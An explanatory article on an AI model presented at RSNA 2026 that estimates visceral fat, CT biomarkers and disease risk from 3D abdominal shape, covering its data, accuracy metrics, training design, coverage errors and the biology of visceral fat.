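# Predicting disease risk from body shape: the AI model presented at RSNA 2026

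## What was reported, and the background needed to follow it

The body-shape model is an artificial intelligence system that uses only the outer 3D shape of a person's abdomen to estimate how much fat they carry around their internal organs and their risk of certain diseases and death. A team led by the radiologist Ayis Pyrros presented it on 30 November 2026 at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in Chicago. The team trained the model on computed tomography (CT) scans, which use X-rays to build a 3D picture of the inside of the body. The team eventually wants to run the model on phone scans of people who would never get a CT.

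The model takes 165 measurements of the abdomen's surface, including widths, depths and circumferences, and produces 23 outputs. Ten are CT biomarkers, which software would otherwise measure on the scan itself, covering fat, muscle, bone, the liver and calcium in the blood vessels. The other 13 are probabilities of health outcomes such as heart failure, kidney disease, high blood pressure, type 2 diabetes and death. The team gave the model no information about age or sex, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape* (2026), which carries the society's announcement.

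In that announcement, Pyrros said the method "could make imaging-quality health screening available to many more people". The phrase should be read narrowly, because elsewhere in the same text Pyrros speaks of getting close to CT-level information about body composition, meaning how much of the body is fat, muscle and bone, and where each lies. A radiologist reading an abdominal CT also looks for tumours, kidney stones and bulging arteries, which the team does not propose to find from the body's surface. Within body composition, the model did best on fat and less well on bone density and arterial calcium.

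The public record of the study consists of a conference abstract and an RSNA press release, *Using Only Body Shape, AI Model Predicts Disease Risk* (2026). *Can AI-Enabled Volumetric Tissue Segmentation Be an Alternative to CT Biomarkers* (Hall, 2026) cites the abstract under a title that begins "Body composition without the CT" and ends with the number of scans, 48,392. No full paper under that title appears to exist yet.

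The nearest substitute is *AbdCTBench* (Chaudhry, Bedi and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a machine-learning conference held earlier in the year. It released a collection of 23,506 abdominal surfaces from 18,719 patients, and five of the eight RSNA authors were among its authors. The RSNA team trained on 23,479 scans of 18,701 patients, so the two studies probably drew on the same collection. But *AbdCTBench* used different models and did not test them at a second institution. Its results are therefore a poor guide to the RSNA model's accuracy, though the paper is a good guide to the data.

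### The team and its interests

Pyrros heads the neuroradiology section at Duly Health and Care, a large medical group in the suburbs of Chicago. The co-authors are Adam Flanders, Lydia Lagari, William Galanter, Muhammad Ahmed Chaudhry, Perry Pickhardt, John Garrett and Brian Layden. Chaudhry is at Stanford University, and Lagari, Galanter and Layden are at the University of Illinois, where Pyrros is also affiliated. Pickhardt and Garrett belong to the University of Wisconsin group behind OSCAR, the Opportunistic Screening Consortium in Abdominal Radiology, whose software labelled the tissues in the training scans.

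"Opportunistic" here means reusing an image that a doctor ordered for one reason to look for a disease that nobody had in mind at the time. Much of the team had tried this before with a cheaper image, the chest X-ray. In *Opportunistic detection of type 2 diabetes using deep learning*, Pyrros, Borstelmann and colleagues (2023) assembled 271,065 chest X-ray examinations from Duly and trained a network to recognise patients with diabetes. That approach still depends on the patient having had an X-ray. For the body-shape model, the team needs medical scans only for training, and a surface scan would be enough for everyone afterwards.

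Pyrros is about to become chief artificial intelligence officer of Lumexa Imaging, a Nasdaq-listed company. In an announcement about another executive, Lumexa Imaging (2026) called itself one of the largest US providers of outpatient imaging. RSNA's release mentions the coming post but lists no financial interests, patents or sources of funding. Researchers do not usually declare these in a press release, so it is still unknown whether anyone on the team holds a patent or a stake in the method. The release does not connect Lumexa with the model. However, a company that sells scans could plausibly gain from a cheap first test that sends some people on for imaging, and a full paper should disclose whether any such arrangement exists.

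### Two errors in the coverage

Phelan (2026) covered the model for the technology site Gizmodo on 1 December, in *AI Is Getting Scary Good at Predicting Disease Risk*. The Polish newspaper Nasz Dziennik published *AI określa ryzyko chorób na podstawie kształtu brzucha* (2026) on 3 December, and Europa Press published *Así puede la IA predecir el riesgo de varias enfermedades* (2026) in Spanish on 6 December.

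Some accounts overstated the number of training scans. Yesil (2026), in *New AI model predicts hidden disease risks from body shape*, wrote that the researchers trained the network on more than 48,000 CT scans. The 48,392 scans in the abstract's title consist of 23,479 used to build the model and 24,913 from a separate Stanford collection used to test it. The mistake roughly doubles the training set and hides the most reassuring part of the design, which is that the team tested the finished model on patients from an institution that supplied none of the training data.

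The other error appears in RuNews24.ru's *КТ и МРТ больше не нужны?* (2026), which reported that a photograph of the silhouette taken on an ordinary smartphone is enough. The team's prototype uses a 3D sensor, which records how far away each point on the skin is. An ordinary photograph records colour and brightness but does not directly measure how deep the abdomen is from front to back. The US Food and Drug Administration has not cleared the prototype, and no clinic offers it.

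### Visceral and subcutaneous fat

The model's main target is visceral fat, which lies inside the abdominal cavity around the intestines, liver and kidneys. Subcutaneous fat, the kind a person can pinch, lies between the skin and the muscles. Radiologists often measure both on a single horizontal CT slice through the third lumbar vertebra, a little above the navel. In the collection that Chaudhry and colleagues described, the average slice contained 218 square centimetres of subcutaneous fat and 147 of visceral fat.

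Individuals vary widely around those averages. The ratio of visceral fat (around the organs) to subcutaneous fat (under the skin) averaged 0.73 across the collection but ranged from zero to 4.46. A measurement that combines the two will therefore describe some people poorly.

The distinction matters because visceral fat tracks heart disease and diabetes more closely than body size does. RSNA's *AI Abdominal Fat Measure Predicts Heart Attack and Stroke* (2020) reports on automated measurements of abdominal CTs from 12,128 patients. Over five years, the area of visceral fat was associated with later heart attacks and strokes, but body mass index (BMI) was not. Mass General Brigham's *AI body composition measurements can predict cardiometabolic risk* describes a second study, in which Vineet Raghu and colleagues used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) in more than 33,000 British adults with no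 history of diabetes or cardiovascular events. Over a median follow-up of 4.2 years, they found that visceral fat and fat deposits within muscle provided information about risk beyond BMI and waist size. These studies show an association and don't prove that removing the fat would remove the risk, but a model can use the association to flag people at risk without that proof.

### What BMI and waist size measure

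Body mass index (BMI) is a person's weight in kilograms divided by the square of their height in metres. Doctors conventionally call an adult overweight at a BMI of 25 or more and obese at 30 or more. BMI requires only a scale and a height chart, which is much of the reason it is still used. However, it doesn't distinguish muscle from fat or account for where fat lies in the body.

Two hypothetical men are each 1.80 metres tall and weigh 91 kilograms. Both have a BMI of about 28 (91 ÷ 1.80²), in the overweight range. One rows competitively, and his extra weight is mostly muscle in his back and thighs. The other sits at a desk, has thin limbs, and carries his extra weight as fat around his intestines. A doctor who knew only their BMIs would have no reason to treat them differently.

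Counting muscle as if it were fat is misleading because the two can be linked to disease risk in opposite ways. In Raghu's study, men with less skeletal muscle had a higher risk. A larger MRI project of more than 66,000 people also found that the amount and quality of muscle strongly predict diabetes, major cardiovascular events and death, according to RSNA's *AI Model Analyses Body Composition to Predict Health Risks* (2026). The rower's muscle raises his BMI, and so his apparent risk, even though it may well be a sign of health.

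A tape measure would distinguish these two men, since the second has a much larger waist. Waist size improves on BMI because it reflects where the bulk is. But it can't distinguish the desk worker from a neighbour with the same waist whose fat lies almost entirely under the skin. The shape of the abdomen above, below and around the line of the tape might still distinguish them, and the RSNA team is betting that 165 measurements capture enough of that shape to be useful.

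### CT, MRI and DXA

CT separates tissues by how strongly they absorb X-rays. Radiologists express this absorption in Hounsfield units, a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. In Chaudhry and colleagues' collection, visceral fat had a typical value of about −89 and muscle averaged about +36, so software can distinguish them at each point in the scan. It can then classify fat as visceral or subcutaneous by which side of the abdominal muscles it is on. The same scan also shows the density of the spine, the size of the liver and the calcium in the aorta, so the team could use CT as the reference standard for many outputs at once.

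An abdominal CT typically delivers about as much radiation as two or three years of natural background exposure. That is acceptable when a doctor is looking for the cause of a patient's pain, but much harder to justify for measuring fat in a healthy person, especially every year.

MRI uses magnetic fields and radio waves instead of ionising radiation. Like CT, it can map visceral fat, subcutaneous fat and muscle in three dimensions, but it is expensive and not widely available. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that both CT and MRI also need special facilities and trained radiologists, which puts them out of reach in places with few resources.

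Dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA) falls between these scans and the tape measure. It passes X-rays of two energies through the body. Bone, fat and lean tissue absorb the two energies in different proportions, so software can work out how much of each tissue is present. Doctors mostly use DXA to check bone density. The dose is usually less than a day of background radiation, and the scan costs far less than an MRI. But DXA produces a flat image in which fat in front of the abdominal muscles overlaps with fat behind them, so software has to estimate the visceral portion, which a CT shows directly. The patient also still has to travel to a machine.

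### Reading the accuracy figures

Studies of this kind often use one statistic for yes-or-no outcomes, such as heart failure, and another for quantities, such as the volume of visceral fat.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person with the condition than to a randomly chosen person without it. Suppose two people with heart failure score 0.9 and 0.6, and three people without it score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair someone who has heart failure with someone who doesn't. The person with heart failure scores higher in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%. Random scoring would give 50% on average, and a perfect ranking would give 100%.

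AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing every score in the example by ten would leave the AUROC at 83% but lower the sickest patient's predicted risk to 9%. A model can therefore have a good AUROC and still give wrong probabilities. AUROC also doesn't measure what share of the people a test flags have the disease, which depends on how common the disease is and where a doctor sets the cut-off.

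AUROC is most useful for comparing methods on the same patients. *Prediction of Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus From Chest X-Rays* (2026), whose authors include Lagari, Layden, Pyrros and Galanter, makes such a comparison. BMI alone had an AUROC of 61% for identifying patients who already had type 2 diabetes, not far above chance. The team's chest X-ray network reached 79% in the same group, while demographic facts such as age and sex, with no image or BMI, reached 74%. A model with an AUROC in the seventies may therefore add little to what basic demographic facts already predict.

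When a model predicts a quantity, researchers report R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions account for. It compares the model's squared errors with those from guessing the average for everyone. Suppose three people have 2, 4 and 6 litres of visceral fat, and a model predicts 3, 4 and 5. Its squared errors add up to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. Guessing the average of 4 litres gives 4 + 0 + 4 = 8. R² is therefore 1 − 2/8, or 75%. R² is zero if the model does no better than guessing the average, and negative if it does worse.

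A model with an R² between 70% and 80% can still make errors that would matter a good deal for a single patient. Chaudhry and colleagues, for example, trained networks to estimate a patient's age from the surface of the abdomen. The best network had a mean squared error of 64.4, compared with 265.1 for guessing the average age, which gives an R² of 76%. Its estimates were off by 6.2 years on average, compared with 13.2 years for guessing the average age.

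A network can have a high AUROC and a low R² for the same disease. The 2023 chest X-ray network had an AUROC of 84% for recognising people with type 2 diabetes. But when Pyrros, Borstelmann and colleagues compared its estimates of HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels over the preceding months, with laboratory results from 15,945 cases, R² was only 15%. They concluded that doctors would still need the blood test, although the network could sort patients into likely and unlikely diabetics fairly well.

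## How a CT scan is turned into shape measurements and predictions

The team trained the network on 23,479 CT scans. For each scan, one set of programs measured the fat, muscle, bone, liver and calcium inside the body, and other software traced the outline of the skin. The network learned to predict the internal measurements from the outline alone. Because both came from the same scan, the team did not have to recruit volunteers.

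Phelan reported that 57% of the patients were women. The figure is 56.8% in the collection that Chaudhry and colleagues described, which is another sign that the two studies drew on the same data. That collection contains every available abdominal CT that a privately owned healthcare company performed between August 2003 and September 2021. Where the RSNA team has not described a step, the earlier paper is the best guide to what it probably did.

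### Labelling the tissues

Segmentation means deciding which organ or tissue each point in a scan belongs to. A person can do this by hand, but slowly. The team used tools from OSCAR, the Wisconsin consortium that Perry Pickhardt and John Garrett founded with the radiologist Ronald Summers. The University of Wisconsin–Madison says that the project has processed every abdominal CT performed there since 2004, and that the AI tools can process this volume in a day rather than the typical six to eight months.

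Garrett, Pickhardt and Summers (2025), in *Methodology for a fully automated pipeline of AI-based body composition tools*, describe how the software works. It first turns every scan the same way up and resamples it into slices 3 millimetres thick, because hospitals scan at different thicknesses. A network then scores each slice for its height in the body, and the software uses the scores to find particular vertebrae. If the scan doesn't cover the right region, processing can stop there. Otherwise, separate networks label the tissues, and the software calculates areas, volumes and densities from the labels. Finally, it formats the results so that a hospital's record system can read them.

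Tissues can largely be told apart by their X-ray density. The spongy bone inside a vertebra usually measures well above 100 on the Hounsfield scale, which distinguishes it from muscle and fat. Counting everything between −120 and −30 as fat would find most of the fat in the abdomen.

Density alone would not separate visceral from subcutaneous fat, because the two are nearly equally dense. The liver, the spleen and muscle also overlap in density, so their shape and position matter for telling them apart. Iodine dye, which doctors often inject to make blood vessels stand out, can also make the blood in the aorta look as dense as the calcium in the aorta's wall. Garrett and colleagues therefore used a different network for each kind of tissue, trained on annotated scans.

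| Tissue | Scans used to develop the tool | Typical measurement | Average in Chaudhry and colleagues' collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spongy bone in the vertebrae | 14,290 | Density at the first lumbar vertebra | 148 or 179 Hounsfield units, depending on the version of the tool |
| Abdominal fat | 9,077 | Visceral and subcutaneous area at the third lumbar vertebra | 365 cm² in total |
| Muscle | 21,084 | Area and density at the third lumbar vertebra | 148 cm² and 36 Hounsfield units |
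| Calcium in the aorta | 7,879 | Agatston score | 1,201 |
| Liver, spleen, kidneys and pancreas | 1,204 | Volume and density | Liver: 1,578 cm³ and 82 Hounsfield units |

The Agatston score adds up the area of every calcified spot, counting denser spots more heavily. The average score is misleading because a few very high scores pull it far above most people's. The highest score in the collection was 37,152, and only about a fifth of patients scored above 1,000.

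The dye also affects the density measurements. In *Longitudinal evaluation of intra-patient changes in computed tomography-based body composition measures*, Pooler, Garrett and colleagues (2026) wrote that it raises the readings for bone, muscle and visceral fat by small, predictable amounts, and they corrected for it. Liver readings are harder to correct because the liver absorbs a lot of dye. Doctors look for liver fat by checking whether the organ is less dense than normal. A healthy liver usually measures about 60 units without dye. The average of 82 in the table suggests that many of the patients had received dye, which could hide a fatty liver unless the team adjusted for it.

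Hall names subcutaneous fat, visceral fat and total fat as three of the RSNA model's 10 CT biomarkers. Total fat is the sum of the other two, so only two of the three measurements are independent. Neither RSNA's release nor the coverage lists all 10. It is unclear whether the fat measurements are volumes, as the release's phrase "volumetric tissue segmentation" might suggest, or areas on a single slice, as in the earlier collection.

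### How often the tools fail

The tools fail on about 1% to 4% of scans from other hospitals. *Technical adequacy of artificial intelligence body composition assessed in external CT* (2023), a press release from the American Roentgen Ray Society, describes a study in which Dustin Pooler and colleagues ran three of the Wisconsin tools on 11,699 scans from 777 outside institutions. The scans came from 82 scanner models and six manufacturers. Depending on the tool, 97.8% to 99.1% of the results were technically adequate. Some failures came from how the hospital had set up the scan, and better protocols could largely prevent these. Others came from the patients themselves. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Opportunistic Screening Consortium in Abdominal Radiology (OSCAR) Project Wins at ISCT Meeting* reported an earlier success rate above 96% on more than 20,000 outside scans.

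Those rates depend on which scans the tools are given. For their 2026 study, Pooler and colleagues started with 17,662 patients who had each had two abdominal CTs at least five years apart, and kept 15,616. They excluded the other 12% because the patient was not lying face up, the scan did not cover enough of the abdomen, or there was some other technical fault.

Failure rates also differ between tissues. Of the 23,506 scans in Chaudhry and colleagues' collection, only 39 lack a fat area measurement, but about 6% lack a bone density measurement for the first lumbar vertebra. Each tool runs independently, so a scan can lack one measurement and still supply the rest. A network can learn from such a scan if the error calculation excludes the missing output.

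A technically adequate result can still be wrong. Garrett and colleagues list the values they treat as usable for each measurement, and for visceral fat area the range is 0 to 1,200 square centimetres. Checking against such a wide range catches a complete failure, but not a result of 150 where a radiologist would have measured 120.

This matters for the body-shape model because it is trained and tested against OSCAR's measurements. Random errors in OSCAR would limit how closely any model could match those measurements. A consistent error would be harder to notice. If OSCAR overstated visceral fat by 5% in everyone, the network would learn to do the same, and comparing its predictions with OSCAR's measurements would not reveal the error. OSCAR's high success rates on outside scans make a large error unlikely, particularly for fat.

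### From the skin outline to 165 numbers

Pyrros described the next step as building a "shrink-wrap" model of the body's contours. To do this for their collection, Chaudhry and colleagues reduced large scans to at most 256 points along each side and smoothed out the noise. A program then found the boundary where density jumps from air to skin and covered it with small triangles. They deleted small stray objects and smoothed the result to get a skin mesh, a hollow 3D model of the abdomen. They promised to publish the code, but their project page lists both code and data as forthcoming.

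According to Healthcare in Europe, the RSNA team took its meshes from the OSCAR segmentations, so it may have made them slightly differently from Chaudhry and colleagues. Chaudhry and colleagues turned each mesh into a 384-by-384-pixel image, in which brightness represented depth, and trained image-recognition networks on the images. The RSNA team instead cut each mesh into horizontal slices and measured the width, depth and circumference of each slice, among other things, which produced 165 geometric features per scan.

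A model that receives the width and depth of a waist can distinguish people whose tape measurements are the same. Suppose that two people's waists are perfect ellipses, one 38 centimetres wide and 25 deep from front to back, and the other 33 wide and 30.6 deep. Both measure almost exactly 100 centimetres around. The first is 66% as deep as it is wide, while the second is 93%, or nearly round. The second also encloses about 6% more area, 793 square centimetres against 746. The difference in shape is useful because a deep abdomen tends to go with visceral fat.

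CT slices at several heights record differences in shape that a single tape measurement misses. For example, two people with the same waist size at the navel may differ just below the ribs, where one measures 90 centimetres and the other 100.

Reducing a mesh to 165 numbers also discards information. Width, depth and circumference are the same for a bulge on the left as for its mirror image on the right, and they capture little about folds in the skin. But the network has far fewer values to process, which helps because the team had only 18,701 patients to learn from. A picture of 384 by 384 pixels contains 147,456 values, about 900 times as many as the feature list. Any 3D sensor that captures the body's surface could also supply these measurements, which suits a model meant for phones.

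The loss may not matter much. In Chaudhry and colleagues' tests, small image networks did at least as well as larger ones, and ResNet-18, one of the smallest, predicted death best. This is weak evidence that most of the useful information lies in the coarse shape of the abdomen. A direct test would train one model on the 165 features and another on depth pictures of the same patients, but RSNA's release doesn't include this comparison.

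A CT scanner reconstructs a circular field of view of limited size, and a very large abdomen can extend past its edge. Where that happens, the traced outline follows the edge of the image instead of the skin, and the measured width is too small. Pooler and colleagues excluded scans with a limited field of view. If the RSNA team didn't do the same, the measurements would be least reliable for some of the people with the most fat.

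### The network and what it minimises

The 165 features go into a multi-task neural network, which produces all 23 outputs at once. A neural network is a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. In the usual multi-task design, all the outputs share the first layers, which might calculate something like the depth of the upper abdomen relative to its width. Each output then has its own small section.

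Training consists of adjusting the weights to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. The RSNA team's loss function appears in neither the release nor the coverage. The standard form for a network that predicts both quantities and yes-or-no outcomes would be, for one scan:

L = Σⱼ aⱼ(ŷⱼ − yⱼ)² − Σₖ bₖ[dₖ ln pₖ + (1 − dₖ) ln(1 − pₖ)]

The first sum runs over the 10 biomarkers. Here yⱼ is OSCAR's measurement and ŷⱼ is the network's estimate, so the term is the squared error. The second sum runs over the 13 outcomes. Here dₖ is 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, and pₖ is the network's predicted probability. This term is the cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. For a patient who has heart failure, a predicted probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the loss, 20% adds 1.6, and 1% adds 4.6. The weights aⱼ and bₖ set how much each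 output counts.

Those settings matter a lot because one error can be far larger than the others. If a patient has 200 square centimetres of visceral fat and the network estimates 150, the squared error is 2,500, compared with a heart-failure penalty of perhaps 1.6. Training would then improve the fat estimate at the expense of nearly everything else. Researchers usually avoid this by dividing each measurement by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies between people. For visceral fat area in Chaudhry and colleagues' collection, that is about 105 square centimetres, which reduces the squared error to 0.23. Calcium needs more care, because a few patients with very high Agatston scores could dominate the total even after this adjustment.

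A model trained to minimise squared error also tends to overestimate visceral fat in people who have unusually little for their shape and underestimate it in those who have unusually much. For example, if ten patients have identical features, but five have 2 litres of visceral fat and five have 4, the estimate that minimises squared error is 3 litres for all ten, which is off by 1 litre for each patient. More training on the same features cannot remove this error.

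Sharing layers can help when some outcomes are rare. In Chaudhry and colleagues' collection, 11.4% of patients had heart failure, so a network trained on heart failure alone would have relatively few cases to learn from. But nearly every scan has a measurement of visceral fat. Training the network to predict fat as well lets the shared layers learn from all of those scans, and the heart-failure output can use what these layers have learned.

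Sharing can also hurt, because an adjustment that improves one output may make another worse, which is called negative transfer. Chaudhry and colleagues tried a multi-task version of their networks, with 10 outputs, and it did much worse than separate networks. With ResNet-18, AUROC fell from 84% to 62% for death and from 74% to 58% for type 2 diabetes. The average error in estimating age rose from 6.5 years to 14.5, which is worse than guessing the average age for everyone.

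They suggested that the tasks might conflict, and that settings chosen for separate networks might not suit a joint one. The second seems more likely to explain most of the lost accuracy. A conflict between tasks might reduce accuracy somewhat, but a network that estimates age worse than a constant guess has probably failed to train properly. The RSNA team evidently avoided such a failure, since its reported results are far better. How it did so is unknown, because the release and the coverage omit the number and size of the layers, the loss function settings and the trained weights.

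The settings also affect what the output probabilities mean. Chaudhry and colleagues gave rare conditions more weight in the loss and trained the networks on roughly equal numbers of patients with and without each condition. Both are common ways to stop a network from ignoring rare diseases, but they inflate the probabilities. For diabetes with chronic complications, the researchers set ResNet-18's cut-off at an output of 0.9. Only about 15% of the patients above it had the condition, compared with the 90% or more expected if the outputs were true probabilities. Healthcare in Europe calls the RSNA model's 13 outputs "disease probabilities", but the team would need to check whether they match the actual frequency of disease.

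The network isn't given age or sex, but its predictions still depend on them. Chaudhry and colleagues' networks could estimate age from the abdomen's surface, so a model can use age without being given it. Part of the apparent link between shape and disease may therefore be a link between age and disease. Leaving age out shows how well the model can predict disease from shape alone, and it lets a phone scan work without a questionnaire. But age is easy to ask for in a clinic, and a practical version of the model would probably do better with it.

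### Where the disease labels came from

Training the network to predict the 13 outcomes requires data on which patients had which diseases. The release groups the outcomes as cardiometabolic, kidney, liver, bone and mortality. Neither the release nor the coverage explains where the team got the diagnoses or whether they were made before or after the scan.

In the earlier collection, the labels came from diagnosis codes in patients' medical histories. Chaudhry and colleagues recorded which patients had type 2 diabetes, vascular disease or chronic lung disease at the time of the scan, and which had already had a heart attack. Of the disease and death labels, only death was an event after the scan, and they don't say how long the follow-up was.

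If the RSNA team used the same labels, its model mostly detects existing illness rather than forecasting new illness. That could still be valuable, since many people have diabetes or kidney disease without knowing it. But "disease risk" would mean the chance of having a disease now, which is not how most readers would understand the phrase. A forecasting model would need data on patients who didn't have the disease when they were scanned and were then followed for a stated number of years.

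Another problem is that patients with an undiagnosed illness, whom a screening test is supposed to find, have no code for it. The network therefore learns to treat the body shape of someone with undiagnosed diabetes, for example, as that of a healthy person.

Different sets of diagnosis codes can also give different rates for the same disease. In the collection, 44.6% of patients had type 2 diabetes according to one set of codes. Another set, which groups diagnoses into broader categories, showed 13.0% with uncomplicated diabetes and 8.3% with chronic complications of diabetes, or about 21% together. The paper doesn't explain the gap. A network trained on the first definition would learn to identify a much larger group of people than one trained on the second.

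Chaudhry and colleagues wrote that Stanford's Merlin collection, which the RSNA team later used for its external test, lacks the diagnosis codes they needed for their own tasks. The RSNA team must have obtained disease labels for those patients another way or used different definitions, and a full paper should explain which.

### Cross-modality training

Pyrros calls the approach "cross-modality". A modality is a kind of imaging, such as CT or X-ray, and cross-modality training uses measurements from one kind to train a model that works from another. Each training example has both a skin outline and a set of CT measurements, but the trained model needs only the outline.

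A multimodal model, by contrast, combines several types of data, such as a CT scan, blood tests and the patient's age, and would normally need all of them for every new patient. The extra data can improve accuracy, but it makes the test more expensive to use.

Ehsan Alipour of the University of Washington, Nicholas Stucky of Providence Health & Services and colleagues developed XComposition, a model that estimates visceral fat, subcutaneous fat and skeletal muscle from a chest X-ray together with age, sex, height and weight. The model is both multimodal, because it combines an image with clinical data, and cross-modality, because it learned to reproduce body composition measurements that came from CT.

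RSNA's *AI Tool Extracts Body Composition Data from Routine Chest X-Rays* reports that the researchers used data from 1,118 patients in 30 US health systems. The model's estimates had a correlation with CT measurements of 0.85 for subcutaneous fat and 0.76 for visceral fat, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With the best straight-line correction, the estimates could account for about 72% of the variation in subcutaneous fat and 58% in visceral fat (the squares of the correlations). Visceral fat, which matters more for disease, was harder to estimate.

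The combined model did better than versions that used only the X-ray or only the four clinical facts. The article gives no figures for those simpler versions, so it is unclear how much the X-ray adds. Height and weight alone provide much of the information needed to estimate total fat, and age and sex give some indication of where it lies. If the clinical facts alone did nearly as well, there would be little reason to run the combined model.

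The researchers suggest that XComposition could run automatically whenever a patient has a chest X-ray, and could help doctors choose chemotherapy doses or interpret kidney tests. Stucky said that studies must show that it leads to better decisions or outcomes for patients before clinics use it. The same would apply to the body-shape model. XComposition shows that a model can recover a fair amount of the body-composition information in a CT scan from a much cheaper image. But it relied on weight and height, which the body-shape model doesn't use, and a chest X-ray shows some of the body's interior, which a skin outline does not.

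Pyrros's 2023 chest X-ray network for type 2 diabetes, described above, was also an opportunistic method. It learned from patients' diagnoses and not from measurements on a second kind of scan, so it wasn't cross-modality training in the strict sense. Six of the eight RSNA authors worked on it: Pyrros, Flanders, Galanter, Garrett, Layden and Pickhardt.

The body-shape model combines the two methods. Its 10 biomarkers are cross-modality outputs, since CT supplies the answers. The model probably learns most of its 13 outcomes as the 2023 network did, with diagnoses and deaths from patients' records as the answers and only the outline of the skin from the CT. Training for those outcomes doesn't require a CT. A team with enough phone scans and medical records could train a model on them directly, and wouldn't have to assume that an outline from a CT scanner matches one from a phone.

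## Why the surface of the body carries information about disease

The outline of the skin could help a network predict heart failure in three ways. It may show how much fat surrounds the organs, and that fat may contribute to disease. It may reveal a person's age and sex, which predict most diseases. Or the disease may already have changed the person's shape.

Training makes the network use whatever information reduces its error, and an accuracy figure doesn't show which information it used. The reason for a high score matters a lot to patients. Someone who scores high because of visceral fat may be able to lower their risk by losing it. A 75-year-old who scores high because their build is typical for their age learns very little from the score. Someone who scores high because fluid has collected in their abdomen needs a diagnosis soon.

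### Abdominal depth and visceral fat

The spine and back muscles form the rear wall of the abdominal cavity, and sheets of muscle form the front and sides. When visceral fat builds up around the intestines, the front wall gives way most easily, so the abdomen becomes deeper from front to back. Subcutaneous fat can spread around the flanks and back without pushing the muscle wall forward. When a person lies face up, as in a CT scanner, loose subcutaneous fat also slides towards the sides, while the muscle wall holds visceral fat in the middle.

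The sagittal abdominal diameter is the distance from the back to the front of the abdomen. Doctors usually measure it with a sliding calliper while the patient lies down. CT studies since the 1980s have found that people with deeper abdomens tend to have more visceral fat, and researchers have used the measurement as a cheap substitute for a scan. It is imperfect because a large frame and subcutaneous fat on the belly and back also add to the depth.

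Waist shape is an imperfect guide to visceral fat because the thickness of the subcutaneous fat also varies. The two people in the earlier example both have elliptical waists of 100 centimetres, but one is 25 centimetres deep and the other 30.6. If both have an even layer of subcutaneous fat 2 centimetres thick, it takes up about 187 square centimetres of each cross-section. That leaves 559 square centimetres inside the layer for the shallower person and 606 for the deeper one, who therefore has more room for visceral fat. But if the deeper person's layer were 3 centimetres thick, it would take up 272 square centimetres and leave only 521, less than in the shallower person.

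The outline therefore doesn't determine how much visceral fat someone has. The model has to rely on how body shape and visceral fat are usually related. Its measurements at many heights along the body should help, because visceral fat tends to push out the upper abdomen as well as the waist, while subcutaneous fat often collects below the navel.

### How visceral fat may cause disease

The review *Multiorgan Imaging for Interorgan Crosstalk in Cardiometabolic Diseases* describes visceral fat as strongly associated with inflammation and insulin resistance, in which the body responds poorly to insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. One long-standing explanation is that veins from the intestines and the fat around them drain into the liver, so the liver receives the fatty acids this fat releases before the rest of the body does. The liver then responds less to insulin and releases too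 much sugar. The pancreas makes more insulin to compensate, and type 2 diabetes develops when it can no longer make enough.

The proposed links between body fat, high blood pressure and kidney disease involve several hormones. In *Visceral Adiposity and Renal Health*, Marques Vidas, Quiroga and colleagues (2026) explain that fat tissue produces angiotensinogen, the raw material for a hormone that narrows blood vessels, and aldosterone, which makes the kidneys retain salt. Excess fat also stimulates the sympathetic nerves, which narrow the vessels further. Together, these effects raise blood pressure, including inside the kidney's filters, where the higher pressure damages the cells that keep protein in the blood. The protein that leaks through injures the kidney further.

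Fat packed around the kidneys can also compress them, which reduces their blood flow and activates the same hormones again. Immune cells in visceral fat release inflammatory substances and are more inflammatory than those in subcutaneous fat. Much of this could lead to heart failure, since a heart that pumps against high pressure for years tends to thicken and stiffen, and retained salt and water give it more fluid to pump.

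Much of the evidence for these mechanisms comes from animals and cells, and Marques Vidas and colleagues note that trials in people remain limited. The best human evidence that visceral fat causes kidney disease comes from Mendelian randomisation, in which researchers compare people who inherited gene variants that raise visceral fat with people who did not. Because people don't choose their genes, diet and income are less likely to distort the comparison. The review reports that genetically higher visceral fat raised the odds of chronic kidney disease by 18% to 47%, and that high blood pressure accounted for about half of the effect. These results make a coincidental link unlikely, but they could still be misleading if the same variants affect the kidneys in some other way.

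If visceral fat causes disease, it is also a target for treatment. The review lists several drugs that both reduce weight and protect the kidneys, including the GLP-1 drugs now widely used to treat obesity. Some of these drugs also reduce inflammation directly, so a patient's improvement isn't necessarily due to fat loss.

### What the imaging studies found

In the largest of the imaging studies, *Body composition in the general population*, Jung, Reisert and colleagues used software to measure fat and muscle on whole-body MRI scans of 66,608 people with an average age of 57.7. They compared each person with others of the same age, sex and height. They counted a measurement as high if it was more than one standard deviation above the norm for that group, which is roughly the top sixth, and as low if it was more than one standard deviation below.

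People with high visceral fat developed diabetes at 2.26 times the rate of people in the middle range. Those with a lot of fat within their muscles had 1.54 times the rate of major cardiovascular events, and those with little muscle had 1.44 times the death rate. These ratios remained after the researchers adjusted for BMI category, smoking, alcohol, high blood pressure and other factors. Most people with high visceral fat would still not develop diabetes within a few years. If 2% of the middle group developed it in a given period, about 4.5% of the high group would.

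The figure of 66,608 applies only to the reference curves. According to RSNA, the scans came from the UK Biobank and the German National Cohort, but the researchers counted later disease only among the 36,317 British participants. They excluded 1,872 who already had diabetes or had suffered a heart attack or stroke, which left 34,445.

Raghu's MRI study of 33,432 British adults also used the UK Biobank, and Jung was the first author of both studies. The two studies almost certainly followed many of the same people, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other. All the participants in Raghu's study were White (American College of Cardiology, *AI-Derived Body Composition Measurements Predict Cardiometabolic Risk*, 2025), so it is unclear how well the results apply to other groups.

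In that study, visceral fat was still informative after accounting for BMI and waist size, but subcutaneous fat was not. This is encouraging for a model whose best results are on visceral fat, but the model is useful only to the extent that it captures variation in visceral fat that BMI and waist size miss. Suppose that BMI and waist size explained 75% of that variation and body shape explained 90%. The model would then add 15 of the remaining 25 percentage points, so it would capture 60% of the missing information rather than 90%.

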